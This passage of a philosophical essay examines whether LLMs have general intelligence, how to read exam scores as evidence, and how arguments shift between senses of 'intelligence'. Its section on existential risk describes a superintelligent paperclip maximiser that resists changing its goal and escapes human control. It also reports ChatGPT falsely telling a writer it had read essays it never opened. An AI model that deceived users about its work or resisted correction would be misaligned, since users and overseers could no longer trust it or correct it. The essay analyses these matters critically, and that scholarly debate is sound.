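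The digging wasp that starts its whole routine again after an interruption is closer to Block's machine, except that evolution, not programmers, produced the routine. Block's condition is a reason not to credit the wasp with much intelligence, but Bruiger writes that instincts are "no less intelligent" if they serve the organism. The table compares the wasp with a bacterium, a crow that makes a tool and an LLM.

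| Condition | Bacterium | Digging wasp | Crow | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does more than run fixed responses | Barely | A little | Yes | Yes, on some tasks |
| Has a body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Keeps itself alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acts without being asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Only the condition about fixed responses separates the crow from the wasp, and people usually mean this kind of difference when they call one animal more intelligent than another. A bacterium also has a body and stays alive, so those two conditions can't explain the difference, though they might still be necessary for intelligence.

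Maudlin's standard of evidence also applies to animals. A chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a person's, so it is reasonable to explain similar behaviour in a similar way. That reason is much weaker for an octopus, a mollusc whose last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago. But nobody trained octopuses on human behaviour, so an octopus that opens a jar is unlikely to be echoing a person. Researchers also know far less about the steps inside an octopus's brain than about those inside Llama. Anyone who won't call an LLM intelligent until someone has traced how it reaches its answers should be at least as cautious about the octopus.

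Searle's demand for understanding is harder to apply. If it means knowing what words mean, it excludes nearly all animals. Searle was willing to attribute mental states to apes and dogs, partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. The same reason might apply to sea slugs, which have neurons but show little sign of solving new problems.

The earlier point about dolphin tasks also applies to bodies. If an LLM counts as less general because it can't move a hand, people should count as less general because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Johnson mentions this octopus skill in a University of California article on the Nature commentary.

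## The argument that AI already has general intelligence

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks answered yes to the question in the title of their Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* By general intelligence they mean breadth across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, together with fairly strong performance within them. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes their explanation in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, which argues against the commentary.

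Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same standard should apply to machines.
4. The best current models meet that standard.
5. Therefore the best current models have general intelligence.

They sorted the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers, which Johnson lists. The lowest is ordinary conversation that can pass a Turing test. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that leading LLMs had reached the first two.

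Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached much the same conclusion in 2023 about much weaker models. They compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but general-purpose, because its programs could include loops and conditions. The comparison is useful because it separates the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. But nobody has a test for intelligence as exact as engineers' definition of a general-purpose computer.

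### Two definitions

Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the important step is the first premise. Chen and colleagues mention the view that not even people have general intelligence, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that view. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), she points out that different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning. That is a reason to doubt that there is a single all-purpose ability, but not to doubt breadth, because someone with ten separate abilities can still do ten kinds of thing. The premise therefore still holds in the sense the argument needs.

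The definition of general intelligence is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues first define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later, when they discuss bodies, they appeal to an alien who talks to us only by radio. Suppose the alien comes from a dark planet and has no sight. It can't recognise a face, describe a photograph or judge by eye whether a sofa will fit through a door. Nearly everyone can do these cognitive tasks, so the alien fails the definition, even though it could still have plenty of breadth and depth.

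This matters for LLMs because, among easy questions, they do worst on visual ones. If a model can't find the coffee mugs with no steam, that counts against it under the starting definition, but under the looser one it may be no worse off than the alien.

In their defence, Chen and colleagues call the first definition only a starting point. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes their explanation that they work from actual and imaginary cases "rather than stipulating a definition". They don't hide the change, but the looser definition supports a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. It supports the claim that models are broadly capable, but calling them "human-level" requires comparing them with people task by task. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes this complaint and also objects that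 they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind Commander Data from *Star Trek*. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so its answer to the title question is partly yes and partly no.

Feser objects that the starting definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are defined as tasks that require intelligence. I think the list of domains mostly avoids this problem, since an examiner can mark a proof or a translation without a theory of cognition.

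### The same standard for people and machines

A person who drives well for half an hour gets a licence, and examiners expect that person to cope with unfamiliar roads. If an engineer had tuned a self-driving car on the examiner's route, the same half hour would be much weaker evidence that the car could cope with other roads. The standard is the same for both, but it takes more testing to find out whether the car meets it.

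The third premise is therefore right if "the same standard" means requiring the same ability, but wrong if it means giving the same observations equal weight.

The difference between what a pass shows about a model and about a person is largest when the model may have read the answers. Suppose a tester thinks a candidate is equally likely to be able or unable to solve a certain kind of problem. Any candidate with the ability passes 90% of the time, and a person without it passes 5% of the time. After a person passes, the tester should be about 95% confident that they have the ability, since 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025) = 0.95. If a model without the ability would pass 60% of the time because its training text included similar questions and answers, the tester should be only 60% confident after it passes, since 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. When the problem is new, the model doesn't have this help, and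 a pass is about as strong evidence of ability as it is for a person.

So some of the evidence is much weaker because engineers built LLMs from human writing, but some is hardly affected. Maudlin goes further and thinks the inference from behaviour fails for today's computers.

A model trained on text may also miss what people don't write down. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, argues that LLMs decide cases the way law students do. Judges sometimes have political or economic reasons that they don't put in their written opinions, and a model that has read only the opinions can't learn those reasons. One reader replied that this is ignorance and not a lack of intelligence. That seems right to me, at least if the model would reason well once it knew what judges leave out.

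### Whether it is all mimicry

Feser thinks more testing would make no difference. He compares the commentary's definition to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner pass off pyrite as gold. He argues that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and that mathematics and science follow from this capacity rather than define it. He thinks we already know that AI lacks this capacity, because its methods can produce only a simulation of intelligence, just as a stage magician's methods can produce only simulated magic.

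Feser's pyrite example helps his opponents more than he acknowledges. Pyrite looks like gold, but it is harder and lighter and shatters under a hammer, so a prospector who runs more tests will find out. The magician only appears to saw a woman in half, whereas a model that produces a correct proof has really produced one, and a checker that accepts it hasn't been fooled. Feser can still say that the model doesn't understand its proof, but he needs an argument about understanding that the comparison with a stage trick doesn't provide.

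Feser, like Searle, holds that algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. Yet Llama handled "August" much as it handled "8", though the two look nothing alike. Feser would attribute this to correlations between symbols and meanings, which he agrees an algorithm can exploit. But a brain cell also responds only to physical signals. One of his readers asks how people come to grasp meanings, given that they learn language from sounds and other people's behaviour. Feser refers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a full account of human intelligence, and his case against machines depends on that account being right.

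In a different kind of reply, published in Nature as *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers know that LLMs work by statistically optimising text prediction, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish AGI, he argues, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

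By this standard, if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, nobody would need to call people intelligent, because the brain's known mechanism would account for everything they do. Vannacci could reply that the concept of intelligence comes from people, so it applies to them whatever neuroscientists find, but then a known mechanism doesn't rule out intelligence.

"It predicts text" also explains little, since it is equally true of GPT-2, which failed at reasoning. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that calling LLMs "just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or piece of a word) needs further justification. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he is just a basketball player.

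### The evidence before and after February 2026

Some of the commentary's evidence was weak when it appeared. Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human, over the actual person, 73% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked it about 50% of the time, so these judges were noticing some difference and misreading it. The result shows that the model was good at seeming human, which is only a small part of what the argument needs.

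Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disputed the claim in a second reply in Nature and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that companies train models for the tests, and that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations. They cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate even after researchers removed information needed for the answer, which suggests that the scores were measuring something else. In a study of news sources, models and people often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident verdicts.

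Those are good reasons to distrust a single score. Their economic evidence is less convincing. For example, they cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but such a figure depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology as well as on what it can do.

What they wrote about mathematics is now out of date. In early 2026 the leading examples were solutions to some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed these mostly to rapid searching and recombining of known techniques. According to a research paper on AI-assisted solutions, quoted at Leiter Reports, the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it covered, and four earlier "new" solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. By June, Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) had reported that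 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem, with the main idea coming from the model. (The same article describes a new test on which some newer models did worse than older ones.) A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In mathematics, at least, models have now reached the commentary's third tier.

Several people at Leiter Reports argued that LLMs can only interpolate, or fill in between the examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter answered that when inputs have very many dimensions, almost everything new counts as extrapolation. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent features, and a new input has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training examples on each one. The chance of this happening on all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A model that handles new inputs well is therefore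 extrapolating nearly all the time in this sense. It may still fail badly somewhere, as the cubic did at x = 6, but no one can use the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation to predict where.

The opposing evidence has changed too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, finds that models pass many behavioural tests, but that small changes to a task can mislead them and that what they say sometimes doesn't match what they do as agents. Models also still have trouble with everyday pictures and long jobs. The fourth premise, already defensible in February on the looser definition, now looks true on that definition but is still open on the stricter one.

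### Slow learning

Children pick up a concept from a few examples, but LLMs need enormous amounts of text. A child who hears 10,000 words a day has heard about 37 million by the age of ten. A model trained on 10 trillion words has received about 270,000 times as many.

Chen and colleagues reply that learning less efficiently needn't mean being less intelligent. As Daily Nous quotes them, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level "is just as good a chess player" as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this overlooks how large the difference is. In her view, the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while an LLM learns through sheer quantity. David Duffy accepts that children learn from much less, but asks whether that makes the two processes incommensurable.

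Chen and colleagues' chess example shows only that the two masters are equally good at chess. Most people would guess that the one who needed a year has more talent, and would bet on that player to learn the next game faster. If general intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks, as Chollet defines it, slow learning is evidence against it. Chen and colleagues instead define it as a breadth of abilities, so slow learning matters only to the extent that learning is one of those abilities. Their reply is consistent with their definition, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts Chollet's.

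The objection has also become weaker since February. It concerns training, but GPT-6 Astra quickly learned unfamiliar games after its training had ended.

A commenter at Leiter Reports makes a related objection about energy, memory and computing power, saying that comparing an LLM with a person is like comparing a cannonball with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to rank the two by efficiency. But a system can have an ability even if it uses more resources, just as a freight train can pull a load even though it burns far more fuel than a horse.

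### Figdor's literalism

Chen and colleagues rely on the reader's sense of which cases count as intelligent. The philosopher Carrie Figdor gives a more systematic reason for using psychological words in the same sense for people and other things. Biologists write that neurons prefer, that fruit flies and plants decide, and that bacteria communicate. In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor argues that readers should take such statements literally, and that the words refer to the same things as they do when applied to people.

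Figdor compares words for mental states to the word "see". We understand vision from our own case, but a mantis shrimp really sees too, however different its eyes are. Similarly, people knew water by its look and feel long before chemists found out what it was, and the discovery corrected their idea of what the word covers. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a post about the book, Figdor writes that mathematical models can do the same for mental states, which until recently people could grasp only from the inside. If one model describes how people and flies weigh evidence before choosing, that is a reason to say both decide. She adds that the use of these words is now restricted to living things because of the available evidence, and that advances in AI may end this restriction.

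The best objection is that sharing a structure may not be enough. One equation describes both a swinging pendulum and the current in certain electrical circuits, but the circuit does not swing. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a reply to the book, argues that most of these uses extend senses the words already had, which may concern behaviour alone. A plant would then "decide" in a less demanding sense than a person does. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor answers that anyone who splits the sense in this way must find a principled place to draw the line, without assuming that only people have the real capacity. That demand is fair, but so is asking her which structures matter, since the pendulum and the circuit share one too.

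Figdor's literalism allows "intelligence" to have a single sense, but it doesn't show that it has one. She accepts that science may find that some psychological words refer to nothing, just as orichalcum, a metal in ancient legends, has no place in the periodic table. Psychologists can describe g well mathematically, but they disagree about what produces it, and a similar factor in AI models could have quite different causes.

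### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever go much further than the Nature commentary. They start from what they call simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question and answers correctly when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue that whoever reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that whoever knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people.

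Cappelen and Dever offer this as an argument from evidence, so they don't need to assume that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* calls that assumption functionalism and criticises the Nature commentary for resting on it. If a man is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably suspect him, even though he could be innocent. Cappelen and Dever think Block's look-up machine and Searle's room likewise show only that behaviour could mislead us, which we already knew.

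Cappelen and Dever defend this starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object, and they put our reliability at well over 99%. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, fooled people only briefly. Millions of people have now talked to LLMs at length and concluded that the LLMs understand, which Cappelen and Dever count as strong evidence that LLMs do.

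Cappelen and Dever state the best objection to their argument in a footnote. People may be reliably detecting other people and animals, which happen to have minds, rather than detecting minds as such. Before sound recording, anyone who heard a voice in the next room could be almost certain that somebody was there. The phonograph made that inference unreliable without making anyone's hearing worse. Similarly, fluent conversation used to come only from people, so our excellent record of judging that neighbours have minds and refrigerators don't tells us little about how well we judge machines that learned from human conversation. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily credit fictional creatures with minds even when their bodies are nothing like ours. But the author of a story has already decided that the creature has a mind, so the reader can't be wrong about it.

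Some of the links are also open to doubt. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when a chatbot produces it. They think the conventions of English are enough for that, without any beliefs or intentions behind the sentence. Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays. It told her it was reading every word and praised lines she had never written, but it hadn't opened the essays. Its sentences were false because they had their usual meanings.

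Cappelen and Dever would answer, correctly, that people also make things up and that a bad performance doesn't prove the absence of a mind. But if sentences can be meaningful without a mind behind them, a good answer from the chatbot isn't enough for their argument. They have to start from the observation that the chatbot understood the question, which the sceptic denies.

Even if their argument succeeds completely, it leaves open whether AI has general intelligence. A dog believes that dinner is coming, wants it and acts accordingly, but that doesn't show that the dog can do most of what people can.

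## Arguments that shift between the two senses

After Deep Blue's victory at chess, admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called its later Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, a 2020 language model, earned the description "step toward general intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collected these remarks as examples of a fallacy. For Deep Blue, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

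1. Deep Blue is more intelligent than earlier machines.
2. More intelligent machines are closer to general intelligence.
3. Therefore Deep Blue is closer to general intelligence.

In the first premise, "intelligent" means good at chess. In the second, it has to mean generally intelligent, that is, able to use information to achieve a wide range of goals. This is equivocation, because the second premise is false if the word means good at chess in both, and the first is false if it means generally intelligent in both.

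The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a phrase he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he describes it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle along the supposed continuum was always common sense.

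The argument works if we add the premise that whatever made the machine good at this task would also make machines good at many others. That premise was false for Deep Blue but turned out to be largely true for GPT-3, because developers built much broader models by training on more text and then adding further kinds of training.

So GPT-3, one of Mitchell's three examples, now looks like a real step. That doesn't make the argument from Deep Blue a good one, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task, though it did most of them badly. This breadth was better evidence of progress than a brilliant performance at one task would have been. A small rocket that rises a few hundred metres is hardly closer to the moon than the monkey is, but building bigger rockets can get us much further than finding taller trees.

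The broad models weaken the objection as a general reason for doubt. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that AI kept advancing in relatively narrow areas while the path to human-level AI was less clear, and AI systems have since become much broader. But the fallacy is still easy to commit, because a model's proof of a famous theorem is not by itself evidence that the model will soon count coffee mugs reliably.

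### From an exam score to an ability

Mitchell also points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models scored higher than people on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the tests covered only very limited versions of that skill.

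Exams for people have a better claim to their names, so the same mistake is harder to notice. Cyprus Mail's *Bar exam score shows AI can keep up with 'human lawyers'* is a typical headline. The bar exam is the test that would-be lawyers in the United States must pass to practise. The headline suggests this argument:

1. People who pass the bar exam have the legal intelligence that lawyers need.
2. The model passed the bar exam.
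3. Therefore the model has the legal intelligence that lawyers need.

The first premise is about people, so it doesn't yet apply to the model. People often extend it to the model by saying that the exam "measures legal intelligence". If "legal intelligence" means whatever ability produces a high score, the model has it, but that ability may not be enough for legal work. If it means all the abilities that go with a high score in people, the score alone doesn't show that the model has them.

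Some scores are also less impressive than they first appear. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) mentions a bar exam result that fell to between the 40th and 60th percentiles of human test-takers under more conservative scoring.

A better case comes from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests reasoning and reading and requires no knowledge of law. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models a 77-question test released after their training data ended, so they can't have memorised it. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly. Rewording the instructions and shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference. The perfect score involved some luck. The same model got 97.2% on a larger set of 1,037 questions, which is also excellent, but at that rate it would get 77 in a row right only about 11% of the time.

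Ku concludes that the highest level of the cognitive capacities tested by the LSAT is "no longer exclusive to human cognition". The experiment is good evidence that models can solve LSAT problems. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the test measures the same capacities in a model as in a law student.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why that assumption needs support. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

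They put this more formally. Let F_h be the set of all the ways a person might interpret a concept, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if anyone with an interpretation in F_h who answers all of S correctly must have f*. Suppose that machines can have interpretations outside F_h, and that one of these might agree with f* on every question in S but differ from it elsewhere. A machine with that interpretation would answer all of S correctly without having the correct interpretation, which no person could do.

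A human exam is valid for LLMs if no LLM that misunderstands the concept would pass it. Mancoridis and colleagues say human exams are valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand concepts as people do, which is stricter than necessary because an exam could also catch mistakes that no person would make. But examiners who have only dealt with people have no particular reason to think their exams would fail every machine that misunderstands.

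"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models, including GPT-4o, were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time, but even after defining a concept correctly, they failed to produce a proper example of it 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

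The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current models. It also has no human scores for comparison, and many students can recite a definition they can't use. Its main contribution is its explanation of what could go wrong.

A newer result suggests that the problem persists, at least in smaller models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to ten new cases. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one case right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A person who gets one case right has usually found the rule and, apart from slips, can apply it to the others. One correct answer from this model was much weaker evidence that it had found the rule. The best models of late 2026 are far more consistent on easy questions, as Google's exam showed.

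### Checking a test on a new population

Psychologists have a similar problem when they give a test to a new group of people. They ask whether the test has measurement invariance, which means that two people with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply this to AI. In the usual model, a score on question i is

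Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here ξ is the ability, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, αᵢ is how high test-takers score on the question for reasons other than ability, and εᵢ is chance. On a mathematics test written in English, αᵢ will be lower for children who don't read English than for English speakers with the same ability. It may be much higher for a model trained on many web copies of the question. Comparing total scores is misleading when αᵢ differs in these ways.

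A model can score like a person on a personality test by giving the same answer to every statement. Suppose it answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 each time, including for both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scorer reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues report human averages of 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample, so a score of 3 makes the model appear to have an ordinary personality.

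They compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. The comparison assumes too much, because everyone agrees that the robot has no heart, but whether models reason is part of the dispute. Their practical point, that testers need evidence from models before they can interpret models' scores, doesn't depend on the comparison. A failure of invariance could mean either that the test is flawed or that the ability works differently in models.

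The bar exam argument can therefore be repaired by adding the premise that models with high exam scores also do legal work well. Testing that premise requires giving models legal work. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions, and 13 models searched the web and court decisions for the answers. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every requirement on the attorneys' list and every citation checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. It scored 85.4% with partial credit, but an answer can earn partial credit and still be useless to a client, for example if it leaves out the controlling statute.

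This is a better guide to legal research than any exam, but it doesn't compare the models with lawyers, because no lawyers took the test under the same conditions. The models came out between February and June 2026, and later ones may do better.

LLMs get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether models could help 1,298 members of the public work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or wrong information and sometimes got misleading information back. They concluded that existing benchmarks don't predict the problems that arise with real users.

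An exam question states the relevant symptoms, but a patient may not mention them. Examiners can usually leave out the skill of questioning patients because future doctors also learn it during their training. Someone has to test a model for that skill separately.

### Superintelligence and its goals

An argument that AI could destroy humanity faces a similar charge. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out as follows:

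1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, that is, a risk of human extinction.

Both premises have serious arguments behind them. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better one. People would then have to control something much cleverer than themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the second premise the orthogonality thesis, argued that a very intelligent machine could have a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) as strange as making as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could kill people because they were in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

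Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true but that "intelligence" has a different sense in each. In the first, superintelligence means outdoing people in nearly every area, which they take to include thinking about which goals are worth having. In the second, intelligence is only instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. So the argument is invalid as it stands.

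They then try using one sense throughout. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so one would expect a mind that greatly surpasses them to be able to do so too.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise fails if both premises use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is very good at reaching its goal but is no threat to anyone, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that a machine able to think so widely about its situation would stop before realising that some things matter more than winning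 at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can think about anything people can, including ethics. But it can consider a claim without accepting it, and a cleverer machine will be less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine's only goal is to win at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" is false by that standard, provided that killing them doesn't change how many games it wins.

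Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers replacing its goal with a better one, such as preserving ecosystems. Until it switches, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping the old goal will nearly always produce more, so the maximiser keeps it. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser unless it changes its goal, and offers it a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then agrees to change because doing so results in more paperclips.

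This answers the charge that the limit is arbitrary. A confidence trickster may understand a victim's feelings and the ethics of fraud better than most people do, and use that understanding to steal more. Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence" combines the ability to handle a wide range of situations with a disposition to adopt better goals. The first premise needs only the wide range. In the sense used here, the argument can be repaired:

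1. AI may well become far better than people at achieving goals across a wide range of situations, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. AI with that ability could have almost any final goal.
3. Some of those goals, pursued with that ability, would lead to human extinction.
4. Therefore such AI could cause human extinction.

With the word "intelligence" removed, the argument can't shift between its two senses, but its premises can still be false. Häggström says his reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then give up its goal. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but doesn't rule it out. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that they all hold, and would otherwise put the risk of extinction at 10%, should lower it to 7% if the true morality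 protects people. But it might not protect them. If pleasure is all that matters, a machine might replace people with something that produces more of it.

He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. This assumption is a weak point when the argument is applied to LLMs, because nobody programs them with one explicit goal such as making paperclips. Finding out whether they acquire stable goals in training requires experiments, because the answer doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

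The repaired argument also concludes only that extinction could happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from the theoretical possibility of intelligent AI with bad goals to the claim that such AI is likely. That inference shifts the meaning of "can", and repairing it requires evidence about the goals that developers' methods actually produce.

### "It is only pattern matching"

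The word can also shift in an argument that there is little to worry about:

1. An LLM only matches patterns in text.
2. Whatever only matches patterns is not intelligent.
3. Whatever is not intelligent can't do much, and so can't be dangerous.
4. Therefore an LLM can't do much, and can't be dangerous.

The second premise is most plausible if "intelligent" means that a system understands what it is doing. The third is plausible only if the word means that a system is good at achieving things. If the word refers to understanding in both premises, the third is false, because a chess program will take its opponent's queen even though it doesn't understand that it is playing a game.

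Block's look-up machine, which he thought had no intelligence at all, is an even clearer counterexample. If someone connected it to a bank's computers and it sent the commands a skilled thief would send, the bank would lose just as much money.

If "intelligence" means capability in both places, the third premise is much closer to the truth, though still not quite true, since a virus can kill millions of people while being good only at spreading. But the second premise then becomes a claim about what pattern matching can achieve, and calling a method pattern matching doesn't establish any limit on what it can do. Models that produce new proofs and learn unfamiliar games can evidently do a good deal, whatever their method should be called.

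People on both sides of the previous dispute agree on this. Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument for existential risk, still warn that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They also quote Bostrom's remark that the concerns of his book on superintelligence don't seem to depend on whether a machine has "true intentionality", roughly whether its thoughts are really about anything.

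How a system works can still be evidence of what it will do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Mitchell, asks whether an LLM reasons like a person or only produces text that looks like reasoning. It says the answer determines how far people can trust the model and how closely they must supervise it. That suggests a better version of the sceptic's argument. A model that relies on patterns from its training text may fail on tasks unlike anything in that text, and researchers can test this by giving it such tasks. If it fails, it is less capable than its exam scores suggest, but it may be no less dangerous, because a hospital that trusted the scores could already be using it.

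## How the word shapes what people expect

The words "artificial intelligence" in a brochure might be enough to make a manager overrate a model, even if the manager has not followed any argument about exam scores. Many critics of the field think so. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, a phrase like "thinking machine" is a metaphor that "deeply colors our expectations".

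That is a causal claim, so researchers can test it by describing the same system to different people in different words. Most of the effects they have found are smaller than the critics expect, and one of the largest is in the opposite direction.

### One system under ten names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In their first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten names on scales from 1 to 5, without being told what the software did. Here are the averages for seven of the names.

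| Name | Capable | Human-like | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 1.65 | 3.25 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 3.51 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 3.76 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 | 3.82 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.66 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 | 3.19 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.68 |

"Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten names for human-like qualities, such as having intentions and beliefs, though its score of 2.39 was on the "disagree" side of the scale. People expected more of an artificial intelligence than of a statistical model, but no more than of a computer.

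The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks. The name made no significant difference. Ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale across the ten names, but by about 1.8 points across the tasks, with predicting the weather rated highest and diagnosing mental illness lowest. The margin of error for a name was about a quarter of a point, so the study could have missed a small effect. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made people think of every system simply as "not a human".

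In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker. In one version a system decides which machine part he should check, and in the other it evaluates his phone calls with customers. Langer and colleagues gave the system one of six names, or replaced it with a human manager, and asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system or manager to do the job well.

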